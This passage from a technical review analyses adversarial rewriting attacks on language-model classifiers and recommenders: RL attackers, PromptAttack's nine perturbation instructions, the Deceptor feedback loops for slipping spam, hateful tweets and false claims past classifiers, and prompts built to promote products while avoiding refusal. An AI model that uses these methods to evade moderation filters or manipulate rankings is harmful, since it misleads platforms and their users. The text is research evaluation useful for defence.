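Chen and colleagues found that tuning such settings made little difference and chose α = 1, which removes the meaning term. With that setting, the reversal in the table above would score highest, at 0.93, ahead of the good paraphrase at 0.55 and the copy at 0. The objective also has no KL penalty to keep the attacker close to ordinary English. The attacker may change only three tokens, which limits the damage.

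They tested it on BERT classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. SNLI and MNLI are standard collections of such pairs, and the mismatched part of MNLI comes from kinds of text that the training data lacks. The table gives the victim's accuracy after the attack, with the average number of queries:

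| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.0% (13 queries) | 0.9% (15) | 0.8% (16) |
| Same attacker, untrained | 5.7% (18) | 3.0% (14) | 2.1% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.0% (60) | 9.6% (78) | 8.3% (86) |

Training helped RL-ATTACK on all three sets, but it had little room to improve. With a made-up starting accuracy of 90% for the victim on SNLI, training would have raised the success rate from 93.6% to 97.7%. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of Roth and colleagues' paraphraser with beam search from 14.5% to 85.5% on reviews. The difference is probably due to what each attacker could do before training. Untrained RL-ATTACK already uses the victim's confidence to search for weak points, with no grammar check to restrict it, while the untuned paraphraser writes 48 ordinary paraphrases without any information about the victim.

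Training also made the altered sentences more similar to the originals, even though similarity wasn't rewarded. Average similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.65 on SNLI and from 0.58 to 0.70 on matched MNLI, perhaps because a better attacker needs fewer changes. These values are still low for edits to a few tokens, but they can't be compared with the 0.8 threshold that Roth and colleagues used, because they come from a different encoder.

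Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has no explicit grammar constraint, and they did not ask people whether the correct label had survived. A single word can change the correct label in this task. If the first sentence mentions a dog and the attacker changes "animal" to "cat" in the second, the first sentence no longer implies the second and the victim should change its answer. Their own example leaves the correct label unchanged. The attacker replaced a full stop with the letter g, so that a sentence ended in "peopleg". A reader would take this for a typing error, but BERT went from 92% confidence in the right answer to 58% confidence in a wrong one.

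## Prompts that make a language model fool a language-model classifier

The fine-tuned rewriters had to be trained before attacking, and most of that training used queries to the victim model. PromptAttack skips this training. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024) ask a chat model to write a misleading text and then test the text on the same model. (The lead author is not the Xu who worked on *R&R*.) They first posted the work in October 2023, and their victims, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, are now several generations old.

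A chat model can classify text without being trained for the task. The prompt describes the task, for example by asking whether a sentence's tone is positive or negative, and the model's answer is the label. The same model can therefore be both attacker and victim, with a different prompt for each role.

### The attack prompt

The prompt has three parts. The original input contains the text and its true label. The attack objective is to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning and "should be classified as" some other label. The attack guidance contains one instruction for altering the sentence and another to output nothing else.

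The objective is ambiguous because it doesn't specify that the classifier should make a mistake. A model told that its new sentence should be classified as positive can comply by writing a positive sentence. Only the condition that the meaning stay the same rules this out, and the two conditions conflict unless the model infers that the text is meant to deceive.

There are nine possible instructions, in three groups:

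- **Characters.** Put typos in up to two words, change up to two letters, or add up to two characters at the end.
- **Words.** Replace up to two words with synonyms, delete up to two that contribute nothing, or add up to two neutral ones.
- **Sentences.** Append a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3", paraphrase the sentence, or change its syntax.

Only paraphrasing and changing the syntax are rewriting in the ordinary sense. The synonym instruction produces a word-substitution attack, and typos and added handles damage the text but keep its original wording. In one published success, the only change was adding ":)" to a scornful film review. Xu and colleagues count adding a handle as a sentence-level change, so their finding that sentence-level changes are the strongest isn't about rewriting alone.

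### The filter and the two variants

A fidelity filter checks each candidate before the victim sees it. The candidate x' must satisfy

(share of words changed) ≤ τ1 and BERTScore(x, x') ≥ τ2

If it fails either test, the program submits the original text instead, and the attack on that text fails.

For character and word changes, τ1 is 15%, so a sentence needs at least 14 words before two of them can change. For the sentence-level instructions τ1 is 100%, so only τ2 limits the changes. Xu and colleagues set τ2 separately for each task, between 0.924 and 0.938. The two sentences about a project's complete success and complete failure had a BERTScore of 0.9644, so they would pass all of these thresholds if both groups computed the score in the same way.

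The few-shot variant adds five examples to the guidance, each a sentence and its altered version joined by an arrow. The examples illustrate the instruction, for instance by showing what a paraphrase looks like. They were not chosen for having fooled a classifier, unlike the examples in few-shot prompts that use successful rewrites from a fine-tuned model.

The ensemble variant rewrites each text with all nine instructions. Of the rewrites that fool the victim, it keeps the one with the highest BERTScore. This takes nine rewrite requests and up to nine label requests per text, and the attacker needs to see only the victim's predicted labels.

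### What the five examples changed

Xu and colleagues tested the ensemble on six datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. One of them, SST-2, contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The other five require the victim to compare two texts, for instance to decide whether two questions are duplicates or whether one statement follows from another.

They compared it with AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial versions of GLUE texts that earlier attacks produced against BERT and similar models. The table gives success rates averaged over the six sets. The last two columns come from runs without the fidelity filter.

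| Victim | AdvGLUE | No examples | Five examples | No examples, unfiltered | Five examples, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 37.6% | 50.8% | 40.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 40.8% | 63.2% | 61.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.5% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 59.9% | 59.2% |

The best-known result is for GPT-3.5 on SST-2, where AdvGLUE succeeds on 33.04% of texts, PromptAttack without examples on 56.00%, and PromptAttack with five examples on 75.23%. The comparison favours PromptAttack because it gets nine attempts against the model it is attacking, while AdvGLUE's texts were written to attack other models. AdvGLUE also kept only texts whose labels trained annotators largely agreed on, whereas PromptAttack checked its texts only with an automatic filter.

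In the unfiltered columns, adding five examples to the prompt changes average attack success by less than one percentage point for every victim, so the examples hardly affect how often the victim errs. They do affect how many misleading texts pass the filter, and for GPT-3.5 more pass. On SST-2, filtered success is 63% of unfiltered success without examples and 80% with them.

The smaller Llama 2 lost 5 to 18 points on each of the six sets. It tended to copy the format of the examples as well as their content. Given a review saying that "too much of the humor falls flat", it repeated the whole sentence, added an arrow, and wrote a second version in which the humour "resonates deeply", followed by a random handle. The filter rejects most such outputs. The larger Llama 2 gained 5 points on SST-2 and lost 2 to 4 on each of the other sets.

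GPT-3.5 gained on all six sets, but very unevenly. The examples added 19 points on SST-2 and 9 on a set about whether a sentence answers a question, and less than 3 on each of the remaining four. The results for single instructions locate the gain more exactly. The table gives filtered success against GPT-3.5, with the five sets other than SST-2 averaged together:

| Instruction | SST-2, no examples | SST-2, five examples | Other sets, no examples | Other sets, five examples |
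|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in words | 4.3% | 3.1% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Changed letters | 17.8% | 18.9% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| Added characters | 3.9% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| Synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Deleted words | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Added words | 21.7% | 33.7% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Random handle | 22.4% | 25.8% | 12.0% | 13.1% |
| Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
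| Changed syntax | 17.6% | 48.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

On film reviews, the examples almost quadrupled the success rate of paraphrasing and almost tripled that of changing the syntax. On the other five sets, they had almost no effect on either. Without examples, asking for a paraphrase also fooled GPT-3.5 less often than asking for a change of two letters.

### Did the reviews keep their sentiment?

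The benefit may appear only for sentiment because the rewrites changed the sentiment itself. The published examples of the two rewriting instructions suggest this. One review advises a director to keep a ski mask, because nothing short of robbery is likely to fund another film. In the paraphrase, the mask "may provide the necessary means to finance" the next project. This drops the robbery, which removes the joke and most of the insult. Another review calls the film *Chelsea Walls* a "triple-espresso endurance challenge", and the version with changed syntax calls it an "exhilarating" one. GPT-3.5 labelled both rewrites positive, and a person who hadn't seen the originals might well do the same.

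Xu and colleagues tried to protect GPT-3.5 by having it reason step by step before labelling a review, but the attack's success rate on SST-2 rose from 77.0% to 85.7%. This fits the explanation that some rewrites change the review's actual sentiment. More careful reading shouldn't make a classifier easier to fool, but it would make the classifier more likely to notice that a review has become favourable, which the scoring counts as an error.

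Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5's rewrites on other models. On SST-2, success was 75% to 90% against both Llama 2 models, BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. BERT and RoBERTa had both been trained on the task itself. On one of the datasets about whether one statement follows from another, success fell from 46% against GPT-3.5 to 24% against BERT and 22% against RoBERTa. High success across such different models is what we would expect if the rewrites were invalid, because every competent classifier will call a rewrite positive if it really has become positive. But valid rewrites could also succeed by exploiting a weakness that all these models share. Human labels for a hundred of the rewrites would probably have shown which explanation is right, but Xu and colleagues report no human ratings of meaning or quality.

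The PromptAttack paper doesn't report average perplexity either, but it does test a defence that discards texts with high perplexity. The defence reduced PromptAttack's average success against GPT-3.5 from 48.3% to 47.7% with five examples, and from 42.5% to 42.0% without examples. It reduced AdvGLUE's average success from 25.5% to 18.9%. PromptAttack's texts therefore rarely have high enough perplexity to be discarded, but this doesn't show that they are fluent. The ensemble's successful texts include some with typos and random handles, which may not raise perplexity much because most of each text is unchanged.

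### One model in both roles

The main limit of the design is that the attacker and the victim are the same model. Someone trying to get past a company's filter usually doesn't know which model the filter uses, and GPT-3.5's success rate against itself may not carry over to that filter.

The transfer results give a partial answer. Averaged over the six sets, texts written by GPT-3.5 fooled BERT 36.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for GPT-3.5 itself. Even this is generous to the attacker, because each new victim received all nine versions of a text and one error was enough. In the other direction, texts by the smaller Llama 2 fooled GPT-3.5 on 38.2% of attempts. GPT-3.5's own texts, also written without examples, managed 42.5%. So the title's idea of a model fooling itself may matter less than it seems: a much weaker writer did nearly as well. (The published transfer rates from the smaller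 Llama 2 to the larger one are identical, on all six sets, to the rates for attacking the larger one directly. Somebody probably copied the wrong column.)

The experiments also lack a plain-paraphrase control. Every request for a paraphrase included the adversarial objective, so it is impossible to tell how many labels an ordinary paraphrase would have changed. This matters most for classifiers that give unstable answers. On the question-and-answer dataset, PromptAttack without examples fooled the smaller Llama 2 on 5% to 7% of texts when the classification prompt contained no examples, and on 83% to 88% when it contained some. A classifier whose errors depend that heavily on its own prompt might change its answer after almost any rewording.

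### Static Deceptor and Dynamic Deceptor

In PromptAttack, the attacker gets no feedback on its attempts. Sultana and colleagues added label-only feedback in two attacks, Static Deceptor and Dynamic Deceptor, which both allow up to eight rounds per text.

Dynamic Deceptor divides the work among several roles:

1. The target model labels the original text. If the label is correct, the attack begins.
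2. A reasoning model explains why the text might have received that label. For a spam message, it might point to phrases like "free offer" or "limited time".
3. A third model, called the red model, turns the explanation into an instruction for rewriting this particular text.
4. An attacking model follows the instruction and writes a candidate.
5. The target model labels the candidate, and a similarity checker scores it against the original from 1 to 10.

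The attack succeeds if the label has changed and the similarity score reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the reasoning model explains the latest failure, and the red model uses that explanation and the score to write a new instruction. If a candidate is still classified as spam, the next instruction can name the phrases responsible. If it differs too much from the original, the instruction can ask for a closer version. The red and attacking models both retain their earlier exchanges, so a new attempt builds on the failed ones. Another attacker, limited to ten queries, also revises its own prompt this way.

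In the main experiments, either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B played every role under different prompts. The reasoning model has no access to the target's internals, even when the two are the same model, so its explanation of what triggered the label is a plausible guess. That may be good enough for an attacker.

Static Deceptor drops the reasoning and red models. The attacking model gets only a fixed set of instructions and feedback on whether its last attempt fooled the target and was similar enough to the original text. Static Deceptor costs about $0.015 per text with GPT-4o, compared with $0.070 for Dynamic Deceptor.

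The similarity threshold was 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues chose 6 because Llama-3-70B, scoring on a ten-point scale, never gave a 3, 4 or 5. It gave 1 or 2 to pairs it classed as different and 6 or above to pairs it classed as similar.

### Success against newer models

The test texts were 100 spam text messages, 300 items from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments, and 100 political statements that fact-checkers had put in their category for the most blatant falsehoods. Sultana and colleagues attacked the texts that the target had labelled correctly. They also ran PromptAttack on the same texts, using its few-shot ensemble and removing both parts of its filter to give it the best chance of success.

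| Texts | Target and attacker | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| Second spam collection | GPT-4o | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Hateful tweets | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| False statements | GPT-4o | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% |
| Spam text messages | Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
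| Second spam collection | Llama-3-70B | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Hateful tweets | Llama-3-70B | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | Llama-3-70B | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| False statements | Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Sultana and colleagues attribute the steep fall in PromptAttack's success to newer models being harder to mislead with small changes and noise. That is believable for typos and handles, but less so for paraphrases. PromptAttack's nine candidates included two free rewordings with no filter on their meaning, and Sultana and colleagues observe that language models tend to soften hateful text when they paraphrase it, so one would expect at least a few softened tweets to get past GPT-4o. Perhaps the five examples kept the paraphrases very close to the originals, or perhaps the two groups ran the attack differently. The tasks also changed along with the victim models, and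 nobody reran GPT-3.5 on the new texts, so the switch to newer models may account for only part of the fall.

Feedback explains only part of the gap between PromptAttack and the Deceptors. A notable share of Dynamic Deceptor's successes came in the early rounds, some before any feedback. The tailored instruction, which names what to remove, probably accounts for much of this early success.

With GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor clearly beat Static Deceptor only on spam text messages, where it succeeded on 51 of 99 and Static Deceptor succeeded on 25. Its other leads were 5 percentage points or less and may be due to chance, since its own success rates varied by about that much between tests. In an additional test at the same similarity threshold, it succeeded on 69% of toxic comments and 59.5% of false statements, about 6 points below the rates in the table. With Llama-3-70B, Static Deceptor did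 better on both spam collections, but many of its rewrites were short fragments that the Llama-3-70B checker had accepted.

### Softened insults and changed claims

Many rewrites of hateful and toxic messages came out milder than the originals because the red model's instructions were to make them so, as the examples published by Sultana and colleagues show. For a tweet that calls a woman by a slur and rates her 6 out of 10, the instruction was to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language". The rewrite drops the slur and says that "this person is a 6". Rating someone like that is still demeaning, so one could defend the original label. For a toxic comment, the instruction was to write a version without aggression or profanity, and the attacker produced a fairly polite complaint about Wikipedia's credibility.

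When a prompt tells the model to remove the offence from an offensive text, a rewrite that follows it changes the text's true label, so the classifier is right to change its label too. Most of the 96.8% success rate for hateful tweets could therefore come from tweets that were no longer hateful. Sultana and colleagues report no human labels that could be used to estimate how many of the attacks were valid.

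Some rewrites of the false statements also change the claim. One statement holds a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. The rewrite says that he "supported" the guarantee, which could be true even though the original statement is false. In other cases, the attacker inserted fictional scenarios and the checker still gave a high similarity score.

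Spam is the best case for the attack, because rewording a scam politely doesn't change what it is. But the rewrites often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a spammer could put the real details back by hand. The resulting text would be untested, and it would contain the items that tend to give spam away.

The automatic scores confirm that the rewrites differ greatly from their originals. On the four collections for which Sultana and colleagues report it, average BERTScore was between 0.80 and 0.89, whereas PromptAttack's filter required at least 0.92. For Llama-3-70B's rewrites of hateful tweets, average cosine similarity was only 0.10, although the model's own checker scored them 7.7 out of 10 on average. Low scores don't prove that the meaning changed, and Sultana and colleagues had good reasons to distrust both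 measures. Still, the Deceptors had much more freedom to change the text than PromptAttack's rules allowed, so the two methods' success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Separate victims

Sultana and colleagues also addressed the main limitation of PromptAttack by having GPT-4o run Dynamic Deceptor against Llama-3-70B. The attacker could still query the victim in each round, but the attack didn't require knowing which model the victim was.

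| Texts | GPT-4o attacks itself | GPT-4o attacks Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B attacks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| False statements | 65.5% | 60.9% | 100% |

Except on toxic comments, GPT-4o did about as well against Llama-3-70B as against itself, so a prompted attacker evidently doesn't need to be the same model as its victim. Attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded more often when they came from Llama-3-70B itself than when they came from GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues take the results as a sign that success depends on how well the attacker writes, but the similarity checker seems at least as important. GPT-4o judges similarity more strictly and had the higher threshold, so it would have rejected some of the rewrites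 that Llama-3-70B accepted from itself.

In a separate test, between 68% and 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites also fooled other classifiers that had played no part in the attack. The rate was lowest for toxic comments rewritten by GPT-4o and reached 100% for hateful tweets rewritten by either model. These percentages leave out the texts on which the original attack failed. For toxic comments rewritten by GPT-4o, 75% of the attacks succeeded and 68.5% of those successes transferred, so about 51% of the comments fooled both classifiers. The 100% transfer rate for hateful tweets is again what one would see if the rewrites were no longer hateful.

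### Three defences

Sultana and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, a language model asked to spot tampering, and automatic paraphrasing. None worked well.

The perplexity filter, set to flag at most 1% of unaltered texts, missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites and 77% to 100% of Static Deceptor's. A version that looked at five words at a time missed nearly all of both. Apart from the examples, these results are the study's only evidence about fluency, and they are limited in the same way as PromptAttack's. The unaltered texts are spam, tweets and angry comments, many of which must already have high perplexity, so a rewrite can be quite clumsy and still fall below the threshold.

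The language model used to detect tampering did worse than chance in several cases. With GPT-4o and toxic comments, it flagged 26% of the originals but only 4% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites. It may have been reacting to abusive language, which was less common in the rewrites.

In the last defence, GPT-4o paraphrased each incoming text before the target labelled it, to try to undo the attack's rewording. For GPT-4o's Dynamic Deceptor rewrites, this restored the original label in 22% to 25% of the spam cases but only 1% to 2% of the hateful and toxic ones. Sultana and colleagues attribute the difference to the paraphraser avoiding hateful text. The attacker may equally have already deleted the insults, leaving nothing for a paraphrase to restore.

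## Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same task

The tuned paraphrasers and the prompted attackers faced different victims under different rules, so their success rates don't show which kind of attacker is better. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) ran both kinds against the same victims, which were recommenders rather than classifiers. A recommender ranks a shop's products for each customer, and the attacker is a seller who rewrites a product's description to move it up the ranking.

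A recommender gives each customer u and item i a score, Θ(u, i), such as a predicted rating, and ranks the items from highest score to lowest. It computes the score partly from an embedding of the item's description. Rewriting the description can therefore raise the score, much as rewriting a review can lower a classifier's confidence. An attacker can use the same tools on both systems: score feedback, fine-tuning against the victim's output, and prompts that contain earlier rewrites.

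Attack success rate and valid success don't apply to a recommender, because a product description has no true label. An attack can only move a product up or down relative to other products, and one description has to work on all customers at once. The seller is also free to add praise, since calling a charger "the highest quality" doesn't change the charger. Adding the same phrase to a scornful review could change the review's true label, so a trick that works on a recommender might be invalid against a sentiment classifier.

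### Training a model to promote products

The fine-tuned attacker is called ATR-2FT, for two-phase fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues built one version on OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, and another on POINTER, which builds a text around keywords from the original.

In the first phase, domain adaptation, the model trains for ten passes on all the product descriptions in a dataset, so that it learns to write like a seller of books or electronics. For OPT, the loss L_text is the standard language-modeling loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each next word of a real description.

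The second phase lasts two passes and adds a rank-promotion loss:

L = L_text + λ × L_promotion

L_promotion = Σ_u Σ_i max(0, M_u − Θ(u, i) + m)

The sums run over a random sample of customers and of the products to be promoted, called targets. M_u is the highest score the recommender gives any item for customer u, m is a margin of 0.01, and λ is 1. If a customer's top item scores 4.80 and the target scores 4.30, the pair adds 0.51 to the loss. Once the target reaches 4.81, the pair adds nothing. Without that cut-off, training would keep raising the scores of products already at the top, which Oh and colleagues expected to cause overfitting.

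During this training, OPT turns an existing description into an embedding, the recommender turns the embedding into a score, and OPT is adjusted to raise the score. OPT generates no text at this stage, whereas Roth and colleagues scored finished rewrites. Every step is differentiable, so no reinforcement learning is needed. But the link to the finished text is indirect, because OPT has to generate words that have the same effect as the adjusted embedding, and in the tests a different encoder converts those words into the recommender's input.

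The second phase alone produces much of the effect. On books, with a recommender called HybridMF, the original descriptions had an average rank of 542.5, where lower is better. The first phase alone gave 550.5, the second alone 398.0, and both together 366.0.

The promotion loss requires the recommender's gradients. The company that runs the recommender has them and could use the attack to test its own system, which is the white-box setting. An outside seller has to train a surrogate, a local copy that imitates the real recommender and whose gradients the seller can compute. Oh and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 fake customers with up to 50 interactions each. If the victim predicts a customer's next item, each fake customer starts from a random item and repeatedly picks one of the items recommended next, which produces fairly realistic histories. If the victim predicts ratings, the fake customers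 pick items at random and ask for the predicted scores of others. The surrogate then trains to minimise

Σ (Θ(u, i) − Θ'(u, i))²

where Θ' is the surrogate's own score. On the measures Oh and colleagues used, the surrogates came within 4% of the two rating predictors and within 15% of the two next-item predictors.

Although this attack is black-box, the seller has to know which of the two types of model the victim is and, for rating predictors, has to see the predicted scores, which a shop would not normally display. Training may also take up to 250,000 interactions, which a comparison of queries per text would not count.

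### Passing the examples to a larger model

The prompted attacker, ATR-ICL, uses Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. (ICL stands for in-context learning, which means learning from examples in a prompt.) The prompt contains five or ten descriptions that the fine-tuned OPT has already rewritten, followed by the target description and an instruction to write a new version that follows the style of the examples and stays relevant to the original product. Oh and colleagues didn't mention an attack in the prompt because they expected the model to refuse if they did. Each target gets a different random selection of examples.

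The prompted attacker therefore needs the fine-tuned one only to produce an initial stock of successful rewrites. Once a seller has these, Llama 2 can use them as examples for any number of products without further training. They come from a model trained on the victim or on a copy of it, whereas the five examples in PromptAttack's few-shot prompt only illustrated an instruction.

Oh and colleagues classify ATR-ICL as a black-box attack because it never changes or inspects a model's parameters. Whether that is accurate depends on where the examples in the prompt came from. If the OPT model that wrote them had white-box access, the prompt contains some of what that model learned from the recommender's gradients, which gives the prompted attacker an advantage in a comparison with black-box fine-tuning.

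The comparison also favours fine-tuning because the second phase trains on the same products whose ranks the test measures, while Llama 2 gets one attempt at each description. The experiment doesn't show how well the tuned OPT would do on products added after training.

### How far the products moved

The tests used about 10,000 books and 16,000 electronics products from Amazon, and 2,000 films from MovieLens, a film-rating site. Oh and colleagues chose 1% of the items at random as targets and used the first 100 words of each description. The recommenders HybridMF and AMR predict ratings, while UniSRec and FDSA predict a customer's next item. All four ranked the books, but only HybridMF ranked the electronics and films.

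The main measure is the average rank of the targets over all customers:

| Rewriter | Books, HybridMF | Books, AMR | Books, UniSRec | Books, FDSA | Electronics, HybridMF | Films, HybridMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 542.5 | 549.0 | 552.1 | 550.4 | 871.6 | 118.4 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 635.3 | 549.3 | 546.2 | 544.7 | 782.9 | 123.1 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 579.4 | 542.6 | 522.8 | 549.7 | 760.8 | 107.3 |
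| Tuned OPT, white-box | 366.0 | 497.1 | 394.8 | 514.7 | 539.9 | 73.9 |
| Tuned OPT, black-box | 385.0 | 529.2 | 456.5 | 540.1 | 726.5 | 92.4 |
| Tuned POINTER, black-box | 380.7 | 527.3 | 523.7 | 550.1 | 945.9 | 88.4 |
| Llama 2 with examples | 536.1 | 526.1 | 433.0 | 534.9 | 614.5 | 104.8 |

The second measure, Appear@20, is the share of all places in customers' top 20 that targets occupy:

| Rewriter | Books, HybridMF | Books, AMR | Books, UniSRec | Books, FDSA | Electronics, HybridMF | Films, HybridMF |
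|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 10.9% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 9.7% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2, no examples | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 24.6% | 8.9% |
| Tuned OPT, white-box | 55.9% | 9.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% | 65.5% | 28.0% |
| Tuned OPT, black-box | 55.2% | 8.2% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2 with examples | 35.7% | 8.0% | 16.2% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 11.2% |

These figures imply that each ranking covered only a sample of the catalogue. If 100 target books were scattered at random among 1,100 candidates, their average rank would be about 550 and they would fill about 9% of the top places. The original descriptions produce almost exactly these results. The best attack on books moved the average target from the middle of the list to the top third and raised a given target's chance of being in a customer's top 20 from about 2% to 11%.

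Oh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces stronger attacks and prompting produces better text. Their results support the claim about attacks when the fine-tuned OPT has white-box access. It then beats the prompted Llama 2 in all six columns on average rank and in five of six on Appear@20. The exception is electronics, where the prompted attacker has the highest Appear@20 of any method. In a note above the results for electronics and films, they state that fine-tuning was best on every ranking measure, but this is wrong for Appear@20 on electronics. The 156.9% improvement they list for electronics is the prompted attacker's.

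A seller without access to the recommender's gradients has to use the black-box version, where fine-tuning loses its advantage. The prompted attacker has the better average rank in four of the six columns and the better Appear@20 in two. The rank differences for AMR and FDSA are 3 and 5 places among roughly 1,100, so I count those as ties. Of the other four columns, prompting clearly wins on UniSRec and electronics, and fine-tuning clearly wins on books with HybridMF and on films.

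For books with HybridMF, the prompted rewrites barely improved the targets' average rank but more than tripled their share of the top 20, so the result is less one-sided than the average ranks of 536.1 and 385.0 suggest. Some books must have risen to the top for many customers while others fell a long way. A seller who promotes one product and can discard bad rewrites might not mind the drops.

The rows without examples serve as plain-paraphrase controls. Rewording alone can substantially raise or lower products' ranks. Llama 2 without examples worsened the average rank of books under HybridMF by 93 places and improved that of electronics by 89. Plain rewording therefore accounts for about a third of the prompted attacker's 257-place gain on electronics.

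Adding the examples improved Llama 2's average rank in all six columns, by between 10 and 168 places. Since the model is the same, this is good evidence that the examples matter, but it doesn't show what Llama 2 learned from them. The fine-tuned model's published rewrites contain phrases such as "best romance books", and Llama 2 may just have learned to add similar praise. Oh and colleagues expect ordinary paraphrases to work less well as examples, but their tables have no results for ordinary paraphrases or for an instruction to write enthusiastically.

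Recommenders also differ in how much they rely on item text. FDSA relies mostly on an identifier for each item and little on its description. AMR was trained on deliberately perturbed text features, and no attack by either method raised the target items' share of its top 20 recommendations. Recommenders built on large language models depend more on item text (*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2026), so they are probably more exposed than FDSA.

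For one set of baselines, Oh and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to separate above-average from below-average ratings, attacked it with word substitutions, and gave the altered descriptions to the recommenders. The best of these attacks, A2T, improved HybridMF's average rank by 30 places for books and 116 for electronics, but slightly worsened it for films. It changed the other three recommenders' average ranks by less than 3 places. Changes that mislead a classifier can therefore help against a recommender, but not reliably.

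### Which attacker wrote better

The evidence that prompting produces better text is weaker. Oh and colleagues found that the prompted rewrites had lower perplexity than the fine-tuned ones, and the prompted versions read most smoothly in their published examples.

Low perplexity is partly a sign that a language model wrote the text, so it is an imperfect measure of fluency. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), successful rewrites had average perplexities between 73 and 111, against 207 for the human-written originals. The rewrites were probably more conventional than the originals, rather than much better written.

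The human comparison did not include the prompted attacker. Five people each looked at 20 sets of three descriptions: the original, a version by GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) and a version by the tuned OPT. They picked the tuned OPT's version as the most realistic 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If each of the 100 sets produced one choice, they picked the original the other 59 times. Had the tuned OPT's versions looked as realistic as the originals, the 91 choices that didn't go to GPT-2 should have split about evenly between them. People therefore preferred the fine-tuned rewrites only to GPT-2's, though Oh and colleagues report that people preferred them.

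Llama 2 also has 20 times as many parameters as OPT-350M, and Oh and colleagues credit its smoother text to its size. Larger models usually write more fluently whatever the attack method, so the difference in perplexity may have little to do with prompting. The experiment didn't test a fine-tuned Llama 2 or a prompted OPT, so it can't separate the effects of model size and prompting.

Oh and colleagues note that the prompted attacker's fluent rewrites often described something unrelated to the product. In one case, it mistook a book's author for the main character and wrote about a young woman's journey. They argue that invented content matters less in an attack, because the seller's aim is to be ranked higher. But it probably matters to a seller who wants to keep the customer's money, since buyers return products that don't match the description. Invented content also makes an attack easier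 to catch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, criticise two other rewriting attacks because the new text often distorts what the item is, so users and moderators can easily spot it.

The automatic scores don't show how common the problem was. BERTScore averaged around 0.8 for the rewrites, but the sentences about a project's success and failure scored 0.96, so many of the rewrites could still have described the wrong product.

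### Prompting and training models of the same size

Two later projects trained larger rewriters, both on finished texts instead of embeddings. In *LANCE*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewrite articles to promote them in news recommenders. They object that ATR-2FT requires knowing the victim recommender's type, that it trains on random samples of customers and items, and that adjusting embeddings makes the writing less natural.

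In LANCE, a prompted model supplies the examples and a fine-tuned model learns from them, the reverse of ATR-ICL. GPT-4o is prompted to rewrite each of 3,000 news articles in 14 ways: five styles, three sentiments and six authorial personas. The recommender ranks the rewrites, and those that lift an article into the top places become training data for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Negative and neutral rewrites worked better than positive ones, so the superlatives that work for books and electronics evidently don't work for every kind of text.

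The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of texts. With w for the text that ranked higher and l for the one that ranked lower, the loss is

−log σ( β × log[π(w) / ρ(w)] − β × log[π(l) / ρ(l)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, ρ is the probability it gave that text before training, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model makes w more probable and l less probable than they were before training. Computing the loss requires only knowing which text ranked higher, so the attacker doesn't have to see scores or gradients.

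*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted and trained versions of the same model, which Oh and colleagues did not do. The task is search ranking. In each of 30 rounds, several language models each edit a document to rank first for a query, then see the resulting order. The prompted model receives a kind of few-shot prompt containing the competing documents from the last two rounds and their ranks. The trained model receives the same prompt, but has first been trained with a variant of DPO on one pair of documents for each of 450 queries.

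A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked first in 72% to 74% of rounds when it competed one-on-one against a prompted version of the same model. Against four prompted models from different developers, it won 60% of rounds, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Under the same conditions, a fine-tuned Llama model only tied with its best prompted rival, at 24% each.

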